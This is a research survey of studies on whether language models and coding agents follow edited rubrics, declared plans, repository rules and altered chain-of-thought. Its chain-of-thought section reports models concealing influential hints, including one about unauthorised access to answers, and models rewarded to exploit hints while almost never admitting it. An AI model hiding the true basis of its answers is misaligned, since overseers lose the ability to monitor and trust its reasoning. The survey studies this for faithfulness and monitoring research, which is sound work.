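Training made the model much more likely to follow edits on the grading task, but its grades were no more accurate. On fact-checking, the model became much more accurate and nearly always agreed with its own checklist, but it was no more likely to follow an edit. Among cases where its verdict matched the original checklist, the share in which it also followed the edit fell from 43% to 31%. The unedited outputs alone would have suggested that the training had worked.

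On tables, the trained model gave the right answer 79% of the time, but that answer matched the result of its own query only 33% of the time. It must therefore have reached most of its right answers from the table and the claim, making little use of the query.

Preference training barely improved Llama-3.1 8B at grading (0.27 to 0.29) or fact-checking (0.26 to 0.29). It can work, but the evidence comes mainly from one model and one task.

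Work on a related problem suggests that the training examples need to include edits. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report on signals inside their own networks. Models trained only on correct reports learned to produce them without relying on the signal. Altering the signal during training and rewarding reports that changed with it removed most of this bypass, without making ordinary reports less accurate. An internal signal is very different from a written checklist, but in both cases a model can match correct examples without using the signal or checklist.

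### When a model should reject an edit

Somov and colleagues count every answer that departs from the edited structure as a failure, but whether it is one depends on what the edit means. A teacher who changes a mark in a rubric may be entitled to make that decision, and the grade should follow even if the model would have marked differently. In the code example, however, setting y to 7 makes a false statement about the program. The function returns 8, so a model that followed the edit would give the user the wrong answer, 14. Likewise, if someone changes an answer in a fact-checking list so that it contradicts the source beside it, a model that follows the edit will give a false verdict.

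The set-up also hid who had made the edit, because the edited structure appeared where the model's own text would be. With the ordinary prompt, a wrong value there looks like the model's own mistake, which is reasonable to correct. This may be why the larger models followed the edited structure more often on fact-checking once the prompt mentioned an outside intervention.

People don't always reach the verdict that someone else's marks imply either. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* analysed human ratings and found that raters' overall preferences contradicted their own scores on the criteria in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the researchers substituted the average scores of other raters, the figure was 28.8%. Nobody had asked the raters to adopt those scores, so the higher figure reflects disagreement between raters rather than a failure to follow instructions. Still, it shows that people's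 consistency with their own marks reveals little about what they would do with different ones.

Corrective edits test whether a model follows a user's changes more clearly than edits that conflict with the evidence. If a model keeps its old grade after receiving the correct rubric, such a conflict can't explain the failure.

For other edits, it matters whether the model rejects them openly. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examines cases in which a model reached the right answer despite an error in its reasoning text. It counts a recovery as faithful if the model points out the error before going on, and as unfaithful if the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. By that standard, every rejection in *Breaking the Chain* had to be unfaithful, because the model could write only a grade, a verdict or a value.

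Checking only the final answer also misses errors from which the model silently recovers. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for checking reasoning one step at a time, 49.5% of the reasoning texts with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. In some, the model used information from memory instead of the supplied material, and that information happened to be correct. In others, the model detected a problem partway through and changed its conclusion, but left the earlier mistakes in the text.

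A required format can leave room for the model to disagree openly. If the rubric has an extra field for objections, the model can note there that the student did explain the relationship the teacher marked as missing. A program can still compute the grade from the teacher's edited marks, and the teacher then decides whether to change the mark back.

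## Whether agents carry out their plans

The models in Somov and colleagues' experiments wrote only one answer after the edited structure. An agent may take dozens of actions after reading its plan, and each action adds error messages, file contents or web pages to the model's context. A decoder can ensure that the plan is well formed, but many agents have no mechanism that makes the model act on it.

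### Measuring compliance in a coding agent

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. Most runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from GitHub projects. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a plan with four phases:

1. Navigate: find and read the relevant files.
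2. Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: run the new tests, and write more, to check the patch.

SWE-agent does not enforce this plan. To find out how closely agents followed it, the researchers sorted each run's actions into phases and calculated three scores:

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run at all.
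- Order compliance is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by that number plus the number of other kinds of phase in the run.

overall compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the paper's example runs, the agent tries to reproduce the bug in steps 1 to 4, reads the code in steps 5 to 7, makes its first edit at step 8 and first validates at step 10. All four planned phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. The plan puts reading the code before reproducing the bug, so in planned order the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three of these four numbers (1, 8 and 10), so order compliance is 3/4. The agent adds no phases outside the plan, so phase fidelity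 is 1. Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores, 0.75, which is about 0.91.

In another example, the agent navigates, patches and submits without running any tests. A missing phase lowers both phase and order compliance, so this run scores 0.5 on each and 0.63 overall. Neither run fixed its bug. An agent that completed all four phases in order and also ran the project's existing tests would score 0.93, even though running those tests is good practice. The overall score therefore barely distinguishes a run that adds a useful step from one that starts badly.

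The table shows the four models' average compliance and the effect of deleting the plan from the prompt. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

| Model | Issues resolved with plan (%) | Compliance, resolved issues | Compliance, unresolved issues | Behaviour without plan | Loss without plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | mostly the same four phases | small |
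| GPT-5 mini | 56.3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | often no reproduction | small |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | mostly navigating and patching | largest |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4 | 0.83 | 0.81 | mostly navigating and patching | substantial |

Devstral-small followed the plan most closely, but it acted almost the same way without it. The DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely and declined more when it was removed. A high compliance score is therefore poor evidence that the plan controls the agent. Devstral-small may have learned the same routine in training, which would be an agent's version of the direct route.

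### Changing the plan

Removing part of the plan could do more harm than removing all of it. When Liu and colleagues removed only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they had with no plan, and resolved notably fewer issues. Removing the validation phase greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's performance, because it relies on that phase to find and fix bad patches.

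Without a plan, a model follows the routine it learned in training, which may include the phase that an incomplete plan omits. The incomplete plan partly suppresses that routine. Plans therefore do affect these two models' behavior, even though both perform fairly well without one.

The evidence from the DeepSeek models is weaker. DeepSeek-V3 tends to skip validation even when the plan includes it, and its performance fell little when the plan omitted that phase. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with shortened plans, but much of the trouble was malformed tool calls. It made them on 349 issues when the reproduction phase was removed, which ended runs early, and on 413 issues when the researchers only added a request to summarise the changes at the end. DeepSeek-R1's results therefore can't show much about the content of the plan.

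Adding that summary made almost no difference to the other three models. The researchers also added a useful step, running the project's existing tests at the start and again at the end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did this already, and their results barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 resolved fewer issues, apparently because the long test output led it to work on problems with the test environment before it had looked for the bug.

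In the reordered plan, the agent had to patch the code before writing a reproduction test. An agent that kept to the old order would score 0.75 for order compliance. Devstral-small also averaged 0.75 on the issues it resolved, so it seems to have ignored the new order almost every time. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order, and the number of issues it resolved rose from 191 to 196, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

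### Why agents depart from the plan

Liu and colleagues propose several explanations for these departures and test some of them. The runs without a plan support the idea that behaviour learned in training competes with the prompt, since each model defaulted to its own recognisable routine.

The plan may also lose influence as tool output fills the context. To test this, the researchers inserted the plan again every five steps. They report that all four models resolved more issues, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, by about 0.02. For DeepSeek-R1, compliance on unresolved issues fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The compliance scores count only the first appearance of each phase, so they would not capture a benefit such as an extra round of validation late in the run. Reminders take little effort to add and seem to help, but the experiment doesn't establish that they help by making the agent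 follow the plan.

Contamination is another possible explanation. If a model saw these issues and their solutions in training, it could go straight to the right patch or repeat a workflow memorised for this benchmark. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on SWE-bench Pro, whose designers chose code that is less likely to be in training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. However, SWE-bench Pro is harder, and the comparison used only 31 issues, so it can't separate contamination from difficulty.

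The researchers also suspect that DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded short-term success too heavily, which might explain its broken tool calls. They did not test this.

### Plans that agents write themselves

SWE-agent's plan is the same for every issue. An agent might be more likely to follow a plan it wrote for the task at hand. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write such plans and then act through a generic executor, a loop in which the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. The plan is in the model's context, but nothing enforces it.

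A rule-based program then compared the plan with the actions. It allowed extra actions between the planned steps, but every step it could check had to appear in the declared order. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, two sets of website tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web) and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent kept to the declared order.

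| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Longer plans survived much less often. These are the percentages for Qwen3.6-35B by number of steps in the plan:

| Benchmark | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
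| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| ALFWorld | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| WebArena | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |

This fall could occur even if agents pay just as much attention to long plans, because a single missed step fails the test and a long plan has more steps to miss. If an agent had a 75% chance of carrying out each step in its turn, regardless of plan length, it would pass the test on 42% of three-step plans, 24% of five-step plans, 13% of seven-step plans and 6% of ten-step plans. These rates are close to Qwen3.6-35B's on SWE-bench. The decline on ALFWorld is too steep for this explanation alone, but each run was also limited to 24 actions, so some runs may have ended before the agent could finish a long plan.

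The measurements are also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with one was 0.31 and with the other 0.34. The program is thus about as reliable as a person, but the two people often disagreed about whether an agent had followed its plan.

### Executors that fix the order of steps

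Oota and colleagues also built four executors that put the plan's structure into code:

- The predefined executor works through a fixed list of steps and never changes it.
- The sequential executor carries out one step, reads the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and hands each one to a separate worker, which is another call to the model.
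- The search executor writes up to four rival plans, runs each from a fresh start and has a model choose the best run, without telling it which runs succeeded.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, switching from the generic executor to search raised success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, and switching to the hierarchical executor raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 36% to 44%. The researchers had tried all four executors on every task and reported the best one. When the model chose an executor for each task itself, success was 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all models and benchmarks, these choices did no better than assigning the same mix of executors to tasks at random.

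Some of the improvement could come from extra computation, since search makes several attempts at each task. To test this, the researchers ran an agent with no plan three times and had the same kind of judge choose one run. The table compares success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Plan, generic executor | Plan, predefined executor | Best executor | Three runs without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
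| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 (search) | 52.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 54.0 | 55.0 | 79.6 (search) | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 (hierarchical) | 41.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) | 30.4 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 47.2 | 37.2 | 58.0 (search) | 45.2 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.8 | 36.4 | 57.7 (search) | 38.6 |

Extra attempts explain little of DeepSeek's large gain on ALFWorld. Its score without a plan is only 60%, even when a task counts as solved if at least one of the three runs succeeded. Qwen scores 76% by the same measure, close to its 80% with search. Outside a simulator, an agent can't always use search, because search requires the agent to undo everything and start again for each plan.

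On SWE-bench, three runs without a plan recovered 5 of the 8 points that DeepSeek gained and 8 of the 11 that Qwen gained, so extra computation could account for most of the improvement there. The comparison is only approximate because the hierarchical executor makes a single attempt, though with more model calls and usually more text than the generic loop. Oota and colleagues point out that writing more text did not reliably bring more success. On ALFWorld, for example, search used less text than the hierarchical executor and did better. This does not show how well the generic loop would do with as much text as the hierarchical executor.

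Forcing an agent to keep to its plan can help a lot, but the benefit depends on the model and the task. The predefined executor comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because it makes one attempt and adds little besides a fixed order. It raised DeepSeek's success rate by 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 point on SWE-bench, but lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Qwen's success rate rose by 1 point on ALFWorld and 8 points on SWE-bench. Gemma-4-26B's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 15% with the generic executor to 52% with the predefined one.

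Fixing the order of the steps also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged almost 14 steps, of which it completed about two. Yet this executor resolved more issues than any other. Completing the whole plan can't explain that result, which may instead come from splitting up the task or from the extra calls to the model.

A plan's apparent quality was a poor predictor of whether it would work. A model judge rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans for the generic executor averaged 2.84 and its plans for search averaged 2.53, although search succeeded nearly twice as often. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's rating and task success never exceeded 0.18.

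### Standing instructions in code repositories

Developers also give coding agents rules that apply to every task in a project, written in files such as AGENTS.md that the agent loads at the start of a session. A rule might specify how to name functions or which testing framework to use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked such rules against real commits (saved sets of code changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

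The researchers had one language model extract the rules and another write a script to test each one. They kept a script only if it passed at least two test cases and its results largely matched those of another, independently written script. In the end, 2,053 rules had both a script and at least one relevant commit.

On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% never, which leaves only 8.3% in between. An agent that obeys the few rules someone checks may therefore still be ignoring others completely.

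The split is probably less sharp than it appears in these figures. Half the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, and a single commit can only give 0% or 100%. Among rules with at least five relevant commits, 13.8% were in between, so the small number of commits per rule explains only part of the split.

Faulty scripts could also account for some of the violations. When the researchers inspected 94 scripts by hand, only 71.3% tested their rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rule, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A script with this mistake will fail almost every commit, even when the agent follows the rule. The scripts also checked all the code in each changed file, including code written before the agent started work. If old code breaks a naming rule, every commit that touches the file can count as a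 violation.

Most differences in compliance between kinds of rule were uncertain. However, agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), and this difference remained when the researchers excluded rules with little evidence. Copilot's commits complied more often than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%), but the two agents worked in different projects with different rules.

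The study also doesn't show that the files caused the compliance. An agent working on code that already uses a certain naming style would probably copy that style without a rule. Controlled tests provide better evidence of an effect. According to Voria and colleagues, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents used tools named in such a file far more often than tools it left out. But files written by developers raised success only slightly, files written by a language model lowered it slightly, and costs rose by about 20%. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* therefore advises developers to leave out the model-written files for now.

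### Harmful deviation and sensible adaptation

Some departures from a plan are good decisions. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy issues, where the bug report probably contained enough information to find the bug. On these issues, its compliance with the plan was lower when it succeeded (0.75) than when it failed (0.81). On hard issues, compliance was higher when it succeeded (0.83) than when it failed (0.68), so the standard plan seems to have been worth following there.

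Following the plan can also get an agent stuck. Each model Liu and colleagues tested consistently resolved a few issues (between 4 and 16) only when it had no plan. In the cases they inspected, the agent followed its plan and wrote a reproduction test, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though the researchers warn that it may have remembered the solution from training.

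In one of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the agent departed from its plan in one way that was sensible and another that was harmful. It had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, and its plan allowed for the tomato being either in the fridge or on the countertop. After opening the fridge, the agent went to the countertop and took the tomato. It then repeatedly opened, closed and used the microwave, and never went to the garbage can. A checker that requires every step in order would treat abandoning the fridge route and never going to the garbage can as the same kind of failure.

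To judge whether an agent was right to change or skip a planned step, a reviewer needs to know what the agent had learned by then and why the step was in the plan. If reproducing a bug is only a way to find it, an agent that has already found the bug can reasonably skip that step. But if a company requires tests before every submission, skipping them is a violation even when the patch is correct.

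The sequential executor makes such changes easier to review because the agent revises its plan before acting on the change. On ALFWorld, it worked better than a fixed list for both DeepSeek (63% against 56%) and Qwen (66% against 55%). On SWE-bench, it worked slightly better for DeepSeek but worse for Qwen (24% against 30%).

Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance scores to monitor agents rather than as a target to maximise. A low score could trigger a reminder or a revised plan while the agent is still working. It is safer not to depend on the model for steps that must always happen. Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest moving workflow rules out of the instruction file and into commit hooks, scripts that run automatically and can reject a commit that breaks a rule.

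## Editing and instructing a model's chain of thought

A script can check whether an agent ran its tests, but not whether a model's written reasoning led to its answer. Free-form reasoning also has no fixed rule like the one Somov and colleagues used to work out the right grade from an edited rubric. Researchers have therefore tested reasoning less directly, by planting a hint in the request and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it, or by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. They have also tried telling models how to reason.

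### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave a model worked examples that pushed it towards a particular answer. The model's responses shifted towards that answer, but its reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the examples.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write a long passage of thinking before they answer. The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and another was that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Among the responses that used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the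 figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

The researchers expected that training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems would make it rely more on its reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate at which it mentioned them rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

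Newer open models seem to mention hints more often, though mainly in their thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases, across 12 models, in which a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The answer text didn't acknowledge the hint in more than half of these cases, and neither the thinking nor the answer text did in 11.8%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking passages and in none of its answers. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Young counted only misleading hints and the studies may differ in what they accept as a mention.

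A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the model. For example, if a hint favours C, the model may write a weak argument for C, and that argument may tip the answer. To find such cases, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took reasoning that had failed a hint test, replaced all of it with three dots and asked the model for the answer again. If the answer changed, the paper counted the reasoning as faithful. Reasoning that passes this check is still not a full account, because it would misinform a reader who wanted to know about the hint.

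Developers publish few such tests of their own models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures.

### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning itself. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and tried four kinds of change:

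- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They had a model reword the reasoning without access to the question.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the mistake and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

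To score each task, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed. The table shows five of the tasks, with accuracy in percent.

| Task | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
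| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra problems, but less than 10% on easy science questions. An answer can also depend on reasoning that doesn't improve it. On logic problems, the reasoning clearly influenced the answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

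Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had already found. Rewording it also made little difference, which suggests the model wasn't encoding useful information in its choice of words.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can answer without it. Somov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for strong code models that ignored an edited trace.

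### When a model notices the mistake

If a model's answer stays the same after someone inserts an error into its reasoning, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have corrected the error. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the price of an $80 coat at 30% off, which is $56, then changes the discount in the model's reasoning to 50%. The model will still answer $56 if it takes its answer straight from the question, or if it checks the reasoning against the question and corrects the discount.

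Models do make such corrections. In one case from *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model wrote, "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%." All the tested models recovered from some inserted errors, including models not advertised as able to correct themselves. Some did so openly and others without comment. The errors still lowered accuracy noticeably for every model except R1.

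A test that checks only the final answer will count these corrections as bypass. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step in a GPT-4o-based agent and recorded a violation whenever the answer stayed nearly the same. The violation rate was 96% for science questions and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the edited step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave its original answer. But Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its prior knowledge, so the science figure partly measures how well the agent rejects false statements. The audit covered only 30 reasoning texts.

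Researchers can better distinguish between the two explanations by reading what the model writes after the edit. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that inserts an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the model's thinking, then checks whether the model recovers, both in the rest of its thinking and in its final answer.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because an edit can change the answer by disrupting the model, even if the model never accepts the edit's content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested seven kinds of edit on nine models, using 600 problems that all of them could solve. Changes in style, as well as errors, could make it harder for a model to get back to the right answer.

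### Editing thinking drafts

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied six open reasoning models, whose thinking they call a draft. In the first experiment, they inserted a step that relabeled the answer options or changed the content of one option, and the model then finished the draft. They counted corrections as faithful if the model made them openly.

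Write A for the original conclusion, A′ for the conclusion after the edit, and φ(A) for the conclusion that the inserted step implies. The draft counts as faithful if

A′ = A when the model openly rejects the step, and A′ = φ(A) when it follows the step.

In one example, the draft was leading to option B, 19%, but the inserted step moved 19% to option C. The model still answered "B) 19%", and its text contained no objection to the new labels. This counts as unfaithful because nothing in the text explains why the step had no effect. In another example, the text explicitly rejected a false option, but the model still switched its answer from C to B, which is also unfaithful.

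On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the models passed this test 46% to 58% of the time on average, and larger models did better than the smallest ones. The wording of the inserted step also mattered. The model QwQ passed 40% of the relabelling tests when the step began "Let me check the options again", and 69% when it referred to the arrival of "a reliable external correction". Xiong and colleagues suggest that an explicit change of direction makes the model re-examine its reasoning. But the second wording also appeals to outside authority, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two made the difference.

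In the second experiment, the researchers changed only the end of a finished draft, adding either a bare statement that another option was correct or a short argument for that option. The model then either answered normally, with room to explain, or had to answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of GPQA answers that matched the new conclusion.

| Model | Bare statement, normal answer | Bare statement, immediate answer | Argument, normal answer | Argument, immediate answer |
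|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 23.1 | 76.8 | 19.7 | 39.1 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 17.4 | 40.5 | 42.8 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 14.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 53.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 17.3 | 11.7 | 21.5 | 27.7 |

Most models followed the edited conclusion much more often when they had to answer at once than when they could explain. Models can therefore use the explanation after the draft to reason again, not only to summarize. For example, the researchers ended one of QwQ's drafts for a question about Tunisia with option B, 39%. QwQ answered B when it had to respond at once, but when it could explain, it wrote that 39% was inconsistent with the data and answered A.

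A model could score low even if it used its whole draft, because the edit changed only the conclusion and the rest of the draft could still support the original answer. Users who want a different answer probably need to edit the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

Reinforcement learning may make such edits less effective. Skywork's developers trained their model from R1-Distill 32B with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Averaged over the four conditions, the rate at which the model followed edited conclusions was lower than R1-Distill's by 11 points on GPQA and 32 points on a set of factual questions.

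### RFEval and silent corrections

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started each model's thinking with a whole passage of plausible but flawed reasoning and let the model continue. OpenAI's o3 wrote the passages, each meant to lead to a particular wrong answer. The benchmark has 7,186 items from seven kinds of task, and the researchers ran it on 12 open models. They counted only cases in which the flawed passage conflicted with the answer the model had given on its own.

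A model is faithful on an item if it meets three conditions:

1. Without the flawed passage, its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or it explains any change.
2. The same holds with the flawed passage in place.
3. The passage changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer.

By this definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most failures were of the second condition, where the model moved from one conclusion to another without saying what was wrong with the first. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction when it restores the right answer. Under a literal reading of the third condition, a model also fails if it openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither conclusion has changed. The 49.7% therefore includes some behaviour that a user would want, though failures of the third condition were less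 common.

The models were faithful on only 24% of coding items and 28% of mathematics items, compared with 70% of legal ones. Han and colleagues attribute this to differences between the tasks. In mathematics, a model has to abandon a flawed step to reach the right answer, and it often does so without comment. A legal question may have several defensible answers, so a model can continue from the inserted argument without contradicting itself.

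Larger models did not consistently score higher. Qwen3-32B scored 73%, well above the 8-billion-parameter version, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 28%, slightly below the 20-billion-parameter version. Training affected scores more than size did. When developers added reinforcement learning to models already trained on example answers, the score fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Such training mainly rewards correct final answers, so it doesn't reward a model for explaining why it changed course.

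Accuracy didn't predict faithfulness once the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks. By this definition, a model is faithful if it coherently follows a flawed argument to a wrong answer, but unfaithful if it recovers from the flaw without saying so.

### Repairing a wrong chain of thought

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tried to remove false claims from a model's reasoning about internet protocol standards. They looked for the origin of each claim and edited it there. Only 22.5% of these edits reversed the false outcome. Some questions contained false statements, which the model could pick up again after an edit. Models also repeated their false claims, often while appearing to double-check them. Correcting the first wrong sentence may not be enough, and a user should read everything the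 model writes afterwards.

### Removing concepts inside the model

Text edits can't show what the model was computing when it wrote the text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervened on the internal activity of five open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The test has four steps:

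1. The model answers a question directly.
2. It answers the same question after writing a chain of thought.
3. The researchers list the features that are active at the answer in both runs.
4. They remove these shared features from the direct run and measure how much less probable the answer becomes.

The last step gives the score Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed).

Removing the shared features clearly lowered the probability, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average drop 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. In a case study, some of the features that mattered to the answer didn't appear in the written reasoning.

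The researchers interpret a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, but it is equally consistent with the common-cause pattern, in which the request produces both the reasoning and the answer. The test also used only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, and the model may have had the least need to reason on those. The test shows which concepts support the answer, but not whether editing a sentence of the reasoning would change it.

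### Training answers to depend on the steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, tried to make models rely more on their stated reasoning. Their software replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from the same broad subject, and the model writes the rest again. The score for step i is

sᵢ = log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾),

where q is the question, a the original answer, r the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the reasoning after the replacement. A score of 0.7 means that the original answer became about half as probable.

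The researchers then trained each model on reasoning with scores between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, the model had usually ignored the fact or corrected itself, and above it, the text was usually incoherent. Training covered only the text after the irrelevant fact, so the model wouldn't learn to write such facts. The software also added the correct answer at the end of many examples.

The table compares these models with versions trained on final answers alone. "Effect" is the average score for replacing a step, and accuracy is in percent.

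| Model and task | Effect, answers only | Effect, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87 | 86 |

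The steps mattered more in every case. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point loss on GSM8K looks larger than the stated margins of error. Training on answers alone may also have made the comparison models rely less on reasoning, which would make LIFT's gains look bigger.

LIFT also discards the examples in which a model recovered from the irrelevant fact, so a model could raise its score by becoming easier to derail. A separate measure, which removes the remaining steps instead of inserting a false one, also improved, so the gains weren't only due to greater sensitivity to odd text. The researchers did not test whether the trained models follow a user's corrections or have become worse at catching their own mistakes.

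### Telling a model how to reason

Telling the model how to reason would be simpler. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu et al., 2025) tests this with 300 questions, each with one of six instructions that a program can check, such as reasoning in a given language, staying under a word limit, writing in capitals or using JSON. When asked to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 broke the limit in its first sentence, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." It then gave the right answer, 15.

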